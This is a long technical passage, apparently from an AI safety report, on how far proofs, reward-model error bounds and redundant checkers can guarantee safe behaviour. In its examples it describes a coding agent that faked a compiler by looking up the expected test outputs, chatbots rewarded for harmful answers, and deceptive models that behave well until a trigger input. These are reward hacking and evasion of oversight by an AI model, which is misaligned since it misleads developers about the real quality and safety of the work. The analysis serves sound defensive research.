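Someone can also prove the wrong theorem. The round-trip theorem for lean-zip is also true of two functions that return their input unchanged and so compress nothing. The library's other theorems, about the compression format, exclude this case. For the zlib code in the Linux kernel, Claude proved a more informative theorem, that the code conforms to the published standard.

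Small details of a formal language can make a statement trivially true. Suppose somebody wrote the travel budget in Lean as $2000 - \text{spent} \ge 0$, with both numbers declared as natural numbers. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines $2000 - 2500$ as 0. The clause is then true however much the agent spends, and the Airlock would correctly accept a proof for a booking of a million euros. Ciliberto and colleagues avoid the problem by writing $\text{spent} \le 2000$, which looks equivalent to most readers.

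A theorem with contradictory hypotheses is just as empty. Proving that at least one real case meets the hypotheses rules this out. To test the budget clause, someone could ask for a proof that spending 2,500 euros violates it. Lean would accept such a proof for the good version but not for the bad one.

AI has reduced the work of proving theorems much faster than the work of reviewing their statements. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the main human bottleneck was comparing the definitions and theorem statements with the original paper by hand. People spent most of their time making Claude's definitions readable. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, likewise write that the difficulty has moved from finding proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions.

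Keles wants people to name the properties they proved instead of calling software "formally verified." When verification took years of expert work, researchers' reputations suffered if their theorems turned out to be trivial, and other experts examined the important theorems. These checks no longer work when an AI can produce thousands of theorems in a week.

The announced goal of a verification project can also be broader than what is eventually proved. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify the correctness of all the core chips of SP1 Hypercube, its system for proving that a program ran correctly. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) later described a narrower achievement, strong security properties for certain parts.

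The proof of the Riemann hypothesis avoided this problem because its statement came from a library that experts had already examined. But the company would need a new statement for almost every function its agent rewrites, and perhaps nobody but the agent would ever read most of those statements. The company could reduce the risk by using a few fixed templates, such as "returns the same result as the old version", and having people examine each template carefully.

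### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed applying this kind of reasoning to AI systems in general, under the name "guaranteed safe AI". In their framework, a world model describes mathematically what the AI's actions could lead to, a safety specification states which results are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI's behaviour meets the specification according to the model. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the world model makes $W$ explicit, so that a proof can extend to $R$.

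Most of the doubts concern the world model. A proof relates a system to a model and can't show that the model matches the world. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* explains why a match is hard to establish for cars and drones. Their models of the surroundings come from noisy sensors that capture only part of the scene, and in open settings the link between a symbol such as "pedestrian" and what is on the road is often incomplete.

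The model doesn't have to be accurate as long as it leaves nothing out. Let $E$ be the set of outcomes that can actually follow an action, and $D$ the set that the model allows for. The guarantee needs only $E \subseteq D$, so a cautious modeller can make $D$ very large. However, the AI must prove that every outcome in $D$ is harmless, so each addition gives it more to prove. If $D$ includes every conceivable outcome, the AI can't prove that any action is harmless, and so it can't act.

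Whether a useful middle ground exists depends on the kind of change. Ciliberto and colleagues list several kinds, and the table shows four of them.

| What can change | What the model must allow for | How the contract can cope |
|---|---|---|
| Other people withdraw from a shared account | Every withdrawal within their agreed limit | Keep that much in reserve |
| A metered service keeps charging | The highest rate multiplied by the time | Stop before the money runs out |
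| A hotel holds a room until a deadline | Anything after the deadline | Finish or renew before then |
| An airline cancels a flight | A cancellation at any time | Always have an acceptable way to continue or stop |

In each of the first three rows, some institution has promised a limit that the model can use. The airline has promised nothing, so the contract can't guarantee that the family will fly, only that they will have an acceptable alternative. Many of the worst things an advanced AI might do are even harder to guarantee against. For example, the Airlock can control who receives a message, but no known model gives a reliable limit on what a persuasive message could lead its reader to do.

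Another reply is to watch for when the model stops matching the world. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends a monitor that looks for violated constraints and can hand control to a simpler, verified controller. This works if the monitor can detect the mismatch in time and the simpler controller has a safe option, such as stopping a taxiing plane. It wouldn't work for a leaked passport, because the system can't take the information back.

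Supporters can also narrow the goal. Ciliberto and colleagues present their system as a version of guaranteed safe AI for agents that act through tools. It needs a model of only the records and services that a contract mentions, not of the agent's reasoning. This makes the modelling much easier, but the guarantee covers a budget and a passport, and an agent could satisfy it while harming people the contract doesn't mention.

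As of late 2026, the verifier is the most advanced of the framework's three parts, since AI can now write proofs that were far too expensive when Dalrymple and colleagues made their proposal. The world models used in the 2026 results mostly describe things people designed, such as processors, operating systems and payment records. The October research agenda still lists the fidelity of world models as an open challenge for systems that deal with the physical world.

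The company could use this today to model its merge process and prove that nothing reaches the product without a verdict from the checker, or that no change can alter the checker's settings. It would get stuck on the specification, because it can't define "harmful" in Lean. It could use an AI model to decide, as the family did for hotels, but its guarantee would then be only as good as that model's judgment.

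## Low average error, and what optimisation does to it

Developers usually describe the quality of a learned model's judgment by its average error. Suppose the company wants to train its agent further, using a reward model that scores the agent's code changes. Let $R(s,a)$ be the score that action $a$ truly deserves in situation $s$, and let $\hat R(s,a)$ be the reward model's score. The developers test the reward model on cases from some mix $D$ of situations and actions, and they guarantee that

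$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)|}{\text{range } R}\right]\le \varepsilon,$$

where range $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest true scores. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the reward model's scores are wrong by at most 1% of the scale on average.

But the company cares about the agent that comes out of training. It wants that agent to have low regret, meaning that it falls only a little short of the best achievable result by the true standard. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and $J_R(\pi)$ is the total true reward that it collects on average. Its regret is

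$$\text{Reg}(\pi)=\frac{\max J_R-J_R(\pi)}{\max J_R-\min J_R},$$

which is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst.

Low average error implies low regret only if training does not move the agent to cases that are rare under $D$. There is good reason to doubt that condition, because training searches for high scores and can find them wherever the reward model overrates something, however rare that thing is in the test data. The reward model's contract assumes that cases come from $D$, and the company may break that assumption just by using the reward model as intended. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) calls the result an error-regret mismatch, meaning that the reward model has low error on $D$ but the policy it rates highest has high regret.

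### One bad answer in a thousand

In his summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers can come in countless styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space. Hardly any training data will contain that style, so a reward model can rate harmful answers written in it far too highly while its average error barely changes.

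To put numbers on this, suppose there are three kinds of answer to a dangerous request.

| Answer | Share under $D$ | True score | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt refusal | 89.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Helpful refusal | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Harmful answer with cat emojis | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The reward model is exactly right about 99.9% of answers and wrong by 1 about the rest, so its average error is 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester who draws 1,000 answers from $D$ has a 37% chance of seeing no error. If training then finds the answer with the highest score, the chatbot gives the harmful answer every time. The reward model gives that answer a perfect score, but the chatbot's regret is 1, the worst possible.

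### How small the error would have to be

A small enough error does rule this out, provided that $D$ gives at least some probability to every possible case. Fluri and colleagues prove that regret stays below a chosen limit $L$ whenever

$$\varepsilon<\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\text{range } J_R}{\text{range } R}\cdot\min_{s,a} D(s,a)\cdot L.$$

- $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward $t$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^t$, and the weights of all the steps add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$.
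- Range $J_R$ is the difference in total true reward between the best policy and the worst.
- $\min D(s,a)$ is the probability under $D$ of the rarest case.

One proof starts from the fact that every case has a probability of at least $\min D$, so an average error of $\varepsilon$ limits the sum of the errors over all cases to $\varepsilon \times \text{range } R / \min D$. The reward model rates the trained policy at least as highly as the truly best policy, so the trained policy can be worse by at most the reward model's error in the difference between them. That error is at most the summed error times $1/(1-\gamma)$, and dividing it by range $J_R$ gives a limit on the regret. This argument gives a bound without the $\sqrt2$, which is consistent with Fluri and colleagues' result that their bound is within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the best possible.

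The theorem's error limit is hard to meet when $\min D$ is small. The chatbot example has only one step, so $\gamma$ drops out and the two ranges are equal. To keep regret below 0.1, the theorem requires an average error below about 0.00007, less than a tenth of the reward model's actual error. The limit is far stricter for a real chatbot. If an answer consists of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers. The rarest can't have a probability above one in $10^{470}$, so the theorem would require an average error too small to measure.

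### When the error bound comes first

In practice developers settle for some achievable $\varepsilon$ and hope that $D$ is good enough. Fluri and colleagues describe one case where it isn't. Suppose some policy has regret of at least $L$, and $D$ gives a total probability of less than $\varepsilon$ to the cases this policy ever visits. Then $D$ is unsafe, meaning that some reward model meets the error bound and still rates the bad policy highest.

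Such a reward model is easy to construct. It matches the true scores everywhere except on the cases that the bad policy visits, where it gives the maximum score. Each altered score is wrong by at most the whole range, and the altered cases make up less than $\varepsilon$ of $D$, so the average error stays below $\varepsilon$. The bad policy receives the maximum score at every step, so no other policy can score higher.

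No choice of data $D$ is safe if there are at least $1/\varepsilon$ bad policies that visit entirely separate cases. For example, if $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and there are a hundred styles of harmful answer, at least one style gets 1% of $D$ or less, because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Developers who collect more examples of that style reduce the share of $D$ that goes to other cases.

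These are worst-case results, so a single bad reward model is enough to make $D$ unsafe, even if real training would almost never produce it. Deep learning often does much better than the worst case, and a reward model that has learned to mark down harmful answers in English and French may well do the same for harmful answers with cat emojis. Fluri's summary therefore calls the results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

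The theorem shows that the company can't derive low regret from the error figure alone, though it doesn't predict that the company's reward model will fail. The company needs something more, such as evidence of how the reward model generalises to unfamiliar cases. That evidence would have to be strong, because training doesn't sample unfamiliar cases at random. Even if the reward model handles nearly all rare styles correctly, a thorough search will favour the one it gets wrong.

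### Penalties for leaving the reference model

The usual precaution is to penalise the model for drifting away from a reference model, normally the same model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is a weight $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

which is 0 if the two models give every answer $y$ with the same probability and grows as they diverge. The policy with the best score after the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat R(y)/\beta}$. If the reference model produces answers in the same proportions as $D$, this formula gives the following results for the chatbot.

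| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Harmful answers | Reward model's average score | True average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 6.9% | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 0.02 | 59.7% | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A moderate penalty is useful here because it lets the chatbot learn to give helpful refusals before the harmful style takes over. But the reward model's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer can't use it to decide where to stop. A developer who tuned the penalty for average quality would have made the chatbot more dangerous, because the row with the best true average has almost 70 times as many harmful answers as the untrained model.

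Fluri and colleagues prove that the mismatch can persist under such penalties. Even if the reference model gives every answer some probability, training on human preferences with a KL penalty can end in high regret if, for each prompt, there is a bad answer that the reference model is sufficiently unlikely to give. This happens because the penalty grows slowly as an answer becomes less likely. Always giving an answer with probability $q$ under the reference model incurs a penalty of $\beta\log(1/q)$, or about $14\beta$ for a one-in-a-million answer, while a bound of 0.001 on the average error allows the reward model to overrate that answer by 1,000 times the scale. However, a small enough error does guarantee that penalised training improves on the reference model, as long as the reference model leaves room for improvement.

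How the reward model's errors are distributed therefore matters a great deal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the errors get larger. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives a million points to an answer that the original model produces once in 100 million tries. A policy that produces this answer once in every 100,000 tries gains about ten points on average, and its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.00006. Its other answers can stay the same, so training has raised the average score without improving anything.

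If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, by contrast, weakening the penalty leads to better and better results. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. They also searched deliberately for overrated text, but using the best find in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by only about 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13. However, Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality. Developers can also prevent this failure by capping the scores, but a weak penalty failed for the chatbot even though its scores never exceed 1.

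### Stating the missing premise exactly

A different measure of drift gives a guarantee that does follow from average error. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use the coverage coefficient

$$C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

which is large when a policy often gives answers that the reference model rarely gives. For any policy, a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then gives

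$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,|\hat R(y)-R(y)|\ \le\ \sqrt{C(\pi)\cdot\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat R(y)-R(y))^2\big]}.$$

The left side is the error on the trained model's own answers, and the right side depends only on the error on the reference model's answers and the amount of drift. A chatbot that always gives the harmful answer has a coverage coefficient of 1,000, and the reward model's mean squared error is 0.001. The bound is therefore 1, which equals the reward model's actual error on that chatbot's answers. If the company could keep the coefficient below 10, the bound would be below 0.1.

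This states the premise missing from the original argument in a form that somebody could try to enforce. Huang and colleagues analyse a penalty based on this coefficient and show that it achieves the best regret any method could guarantee in their setting, up to a constant factor. A KL penalty can fail to achieve this, whatever its weight. But the guarantee is still about averages, so a chatbot with a coefficient of 10 could give the harmful answer almost one time in ten.

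Huang and colleagues also examine the simplest form of optimisation, best-of-$N$, in which the model writes $N$ answers and the one the reward model scores highest is chosen. Their bound on its regret has two terms. One shrinks as $N$ grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The other grows with $\sqrt N$, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain an overrated one. In the chatbot example, the true average falls from 0.85 for the best of 50 answers to 0.33 for the best of 1,000. In their experiments on school mathematics problems, accuracy also rose with $N$ at first and later fell, whereas their own method kept its gains.

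### Accurate reward models that train badly

Even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly, training may make almost no progress. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reward model's scores must also differ enough across the answers that the model being trained is likely to give, as measured by their variance. If the reward model gives the likely answers 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, in the right order, its accuracy is perfect but the model being trained gets almost no signal about which way to change. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long.

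They tested the idea by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models. A larger reward model served as the true standard. The table lists some of the reward models and their accuracy, which is the share of answer pairs each ranked correctly.

| Reward model | Score variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on a standard dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
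| Trained on the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the standard dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true score significantly more slowly than less accurate ones did. In the first couple of rounds, training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training directly on the true standard, but with longer training the imperfect model's benefit levelled off sooner and could reverse.

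The row for the standard dataset is more worrying for a safety argument. A buyer who tests on that dataset will think its reward model is better than the one trained on the model's own answers, even though it does worse on what the model actually writes. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind were poor at training other models and tended to cause reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developers wanted. Results also depended on which model was being trained, so a single ranking of reward models can mislead. A contract for a reward model should therefore name the model that it will train.

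### How much optimisation the data can support

The rise and fall in the chatbot table also appears in experiments. The classic measurements are in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimised against the smaller ones. The small models' scores went up, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-$N$, the large model's score followed

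$$\text{gain}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d=a/2b$ and is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it with 60,000. In their reinforcement-learning runs, a KL penalty worked like stopping early: it did not improve the true score at any given distance from the starting model. They warned that this result might depend on their settings.

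They could not find a clean rule for how the safe distance depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With $M$ human comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}.$$

A budget much larger than $\log M$ doesn't increase the achievable gain and risks making things worse. Ten times as much data therefore justifies a budget only 2.3 units larger, roughly the increase needed to choose from ten times as many answers in best-of-$N$. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the upper limit on the gain by around 10%.

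The proof treats the true scores of different answers as independent random numbers, so comparing some answers gives no information about the others. Real reward models do generalise, so it is somewhat surprising that the rule fits so well. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for people, the rule explained 97–99% of the variation. But all these studies measure departures from another model's judgment, so they can't detect mistakes that the large model and the small ones share.

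*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends the argument to AI systems far more capable than today's. It considers objectives that reward outcomes regardless of how the AI achieves them. In one example, a coding agent runs the software for an energy grid and earns reward for few outages and good results in simulated tests. An agent acting at random could do little harm because it would struggle to get a single change accepted, but an extremely capable agent could find extreme ways of scoring well. The paper gives conditions under which such an agent causes a catastrophe unless people supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

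They assume that fully optimising an unrelated objective almost always leads to outcomes of nearly no value, and that the agent knows its environment and finds the exact optimum. Anyone who doubts either assumption can reject their conclusion. For less extreme systems, their result agrees with Aouad and colleagues' finding that the right amount of optimisation depends on how much the reward model has learned about what people want.

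### Coding agents and the tests they can see

Coding agents' work is often scored by automated tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far passing tests overstates success. The researchers gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, but not the tests that combined those features. In a database task, for example, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test required both in one query. The written instructions already required everything the hidden tests checked.

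Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whatever model they ran on, but they did worse on the hidden ones. The pass rate of Anthropic's Claude Code was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on how it searched for solutions. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those above 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the test inputs and looked up the expected results.

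More search did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases became worse, as the theory of overoptimisation would suggest. But stronger models had smaller gaps, which doesn't fit the simple view that more capable systems exploit their graders more. This is probably because many of the failures came from limited ability rather than exploits. An agent that can't make features work together will pass the separate tests and fail the combined ones without trying to cheat.

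*Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking in a simple test environment, makes this distinction explicit. It defines the hacking rate as the share of confirmed cheats among solutions that pass the visible tests. A solution that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones does not count as a cheat for that reason alone. The rate excludes solutions that fail the visible tests because otherwise a model too weak to pass any of them would have a hacking rate of zero.

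By that standard, the gaps in SpecBench overstate deliberate exploitation. The distinction between exploitation and incompetence matters more for the remedy than for the company's safety argument, since a passing test suite is poor evidence in either case. A better model might fix the incompetent solutions, but if it was looking for loopholes, it might hide its exploits more carefully.

### Measuring the error after training

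A guarantee about the cases that the trained agent actually reaches would be much more useful than one about $D$. Let $\pi^*$ be the truly best policy and $\hat\pi$ the one that the reward model rates highest. Then

$$J_R(\pi^*)-J_R(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \underbrace{J_R(\pi^*)-J_{\hat R}(\pi^*)}_{\text{underrating of the best policy}}\ +\ \underbrace{J_{\hat R}(\hat\pi)-J_R(\hat\pi)}_{\text{overrating of the trained policy}}.$$

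An error bound on the trained agent's own cases limits only how much the reward model overrates that agent. The agent might still have missed a much better policy that the reward model undervalued, so its regret could be high. But the company could trust the agent's reported score to within the bound, which is usually what matters for safety.

Nobody can state such a bound before training, because nobody knows what work the trained agent will produce. The company has to sample the finished agent's work, have people or a better judge score it, and repeat this after any further training. A natural next step is to retrain the reward model on these new verdicts.

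Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of collecting fresh comparisons of the latest model's answers, retraining the reward model and training the language model again. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, especially when they kept the data from all earlier rounds. But the gains got smaller after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method they tried. Restarting the language model from its original state each round was the most robust choice, since models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early mistakes. The models they trained were small, with at most 410 million parameters, so the gains may fade after a different number of rounds in large models.

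Retraining also happens only after mistakes have occurred. The total harm from mistakes during retraining is bounded, but the bound is useful only where no single mistake is very harmful.

### Behaviour that must never happen

A bound on the average error over the agent's own cases still allows rare disasters. With 10,000 changes a month and an average error of 0.001, the reward model could give the top score to ten back doors every month and score everything else correctly.

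One response is to train for the worst situation instead of the average one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the two when few training situations distinguish the intended goal from a similar but wrong one. An agent with the wrong goal can then earn close to the best average reward, so average-case training may accept it. Minimax-regret training looks for the situation where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward, and tries to reduce that shortfall, or regret. The paper proves that any policy close enough to optimal by this measure must avoid the wrong goal. The company would have to measure regret against the true standard, because regret measured by a faulty reward model would have the same faults. Training would also have to find the bad situations.

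Safety also doesn't require the best possible result in every situation. Paul Christiano proposed two separate requirements, that the system do well on average and that it always behave acceptably. Acceptable behaviour includes making an honest mistake or doing nothing useful, but not deceiving the people in charge. The distinction should be clear enough that behaving acceptably doesn't make a hard task much harder. For the coding agent, writing excellent code could remain an average-case goal, with never deliberately opening a back door as the worst-case one.

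Evan Hubinger explored how to train for this. The obvious method is to have an adversary look for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, and then penalise the model. But a deceptive model could behave acceptably until it receives an input that no adversary can produce, such as the factors of a particular 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. Christiano suggested letting the adversary describe a situation without constructing it, as in "an input that contains the factors of this number". The overseer then has to estimate how the model would behave in that situation.

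This may make the adversary's task possible, but it makes the overseer's task much harder. The overseer can't run the model on an input nobody can write down, so it needs a way to examine the model's internals. A guarantee of worst-case acceptability would be strong enough for the company's argument, and unlike low average error, it would still hold under optimisation. Nobody can yet provide such a guarantee for a large model by testing its outputs.

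## Failure rates, and when they may be multiplied

A company that can't get a guarantee for every possible input might buy a second checker and block any change that either checker flags. A harmful change then reaches the product only if both checkers miss it. Suppose each checker misses one harmful change in 1,000. The two rates may be multiplied only if the checkers' misses are independent, in which case both would miss about one harmful change in a million. With 100 harmful changes a month, one checker would let a change through about every ten months, and an independent pair about every 800 years.

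Reliability engineers call such a miss rate a probability of failure on demand. A demand is an occasion on which the component has to act, here a harmful change. Multiplying two of these probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent, so that a miss by one checker makes a miss by the other no more likely. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

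$$\Pr[\text{both miss}]=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two checkers' misses. If each checker misses one change in 1,000, the formula gives the following results.

| Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes joint misses eleven times as common.

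### Programs that fail together

People sought reliability this way long before AI checkers. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. The best-known test of whether such programs fail independently comes from Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. Then they ran all 27 on the same million random inputs.

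Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student remembered only one of these cases. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

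Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original conclusion was fairly modest. They had tested one small problem and accepted that several versions might still be more reliable than one. But they objected to calculating the benefit as if failures were independent, and they advised delaying the use of N-version programming in systems where a failure could endanger lives until more evidence was available.

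Eckhardt and Lee explained in 1985 that programs written independently can still fail together because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose 99% of harmful changes are easy and two checkers always catch them. The remaining 1% are hard, and each checker misses a tenth of those. Each checker then misses one harmful change in 1,000 overall. Both miss one hard change in 100, which is one harmful change in 10,000. That is a hundred times the rate of one in 1,000,000 obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates, even though the checkers' verdicts on any particular change are independent.

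If $\theta_A(x)$ and $\theta_B(x)$ are the chances that checkers A and B miss change $x$, the probability that both miss a change is the product of their miss rates plus the covariance of $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. A second vendor's checker therefore helps most if it tends to miss different changes from the first. If each checker were good at catching the changes the other tends to miss, the covariance would be negative and the probability of a joint miss would be lower than the product.

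*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages were combined to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected. Using different agent systems did not remove the overlap. Among pairs from different systems in which both programs failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs calculated the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them.

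Voting still reduced failures. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and majority votes of three failed 131 times. Trios would have averaged less than one failure if the programs had failed independently. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times, so voting removed the mistakes found in only one program and left those that several programs shared.

The company can therefore expect a second checker to catch some of what the first one misses, but it can't claim that the miss rate falls by a factor of 1,000. It would also struggle to prove independence by experiment, since it would have to test millions of harmful changes to observe a joint miss rate of one in a million. Butler and Finelli made the same objection about software that must almost never fail, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

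### A backup that might be perfect

Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor on its own. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible that so much code had no faults, so the system was required to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less. It is simple enough that it may have no design faults.

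Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found that this difference justifies a multiplication. Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let $p_A$ be the probability that A fails on a randomly drawn demand. Let $p_B$ be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
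\Pr[\text{A and B both fail}]&\le \Pr[\text{A fails and B is imperfect}]\\
&=\Pr[\text{A fails}]\times\Pr[\text{B is imperfect}]\\
&=p_A\times p_B.
\end{aligned}$$

The inequality holds because a perfect B never fails. The multiplication is legitimate because B either had a flaw or didn't before the demand arose, so once $p_A$ and $p_B$ are known, A's failure on a random demand is no evidence of whether B has a flaw. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, picture two urns, one with every demand that could arise and one with every program that B's developers might have written. One item is drawn from each urn, and neither draw affects the other.

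With $p_A=0.001$ and $p_B=0.01$, the two systems both fail on at most one demand in 100,000. Hard cases don't weaken this bound, because the calculation already makes the worst-case assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

$p_B$ is the probability that the backup is imperfect, not its failure rate, so a backup with $p_B=0.01$ has a 99% chance of never failing. A backup that fails on 1% of demands is certainly imperfect, so its $p_B$ is 1 and the bound is no better than for A alone.

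The difference matters over a long period. Suppose the company's checker is A, with a miss rate of 0.001, and the agent submits 1,200 harmful changes a year. With B in place, the expected number that get through is at most 0.012 a year. But there is a 99% chance that B is perfect and none ever gets through, and a 1% chance that B has a flaw and as many as 1.2 a year might get through, the same as without B. A system with a steady failure rate of one in 100,000 will almost certainly fail if it runs for long enough, whereas with a possibly perfect B, the chance of ever having a failure stays at or below 1%.

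Littlewood and Rushby call a system "perfect" if it never fails in a way that matters for safety. A system that matches its specification may still not be perfect, because the specification may be wrong. A formal proof that B matches its specification is therefore good evidence for a small $p_B$ but can't reduce it to zero. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of $p_B$ between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for a simple system that engineers have verified thoroughly.

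### Uncertainty about the two numbers

In practice nobody knows $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If A fails in a test, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood what the system has to do, and that B has the same misunderstanding built in. Littlewood and Rushby put all such worries into one term, $C$, the probability that some common cause defeats both systems. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessor's estimates of the two numbers when there is no common cause, then

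$$\Pr[\text{system fails}]\le C+(1-C)\,P_A\,P_B.$$

They suggest 0.00001 as a plausible and cautious value for $C$ in a well-designed protection system, partly because British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors claim no lower value for common causes. With 0.001 and 0.01 for the other two, the bound is about 0.00002. If engineers improved both to 0.0001, the product would fall to one in 100 million, but the bound would still be just above 0.00001. At that point the company should spend its money looking for common causes, such as a server that both checkers run on or an incomplete definition of "harmful".

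Another method avoids estimating $C$. Littlewood and Povyakalo proved that assessors can "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Someone who is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that $p_B$ is below 0.0001 can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. The two beliefs need not be independent. But the method sets no limit on how high the failure rate could be in the remaining 15% of cases, so a weaker claim held with 99.9% confidence may be more useful than this one.

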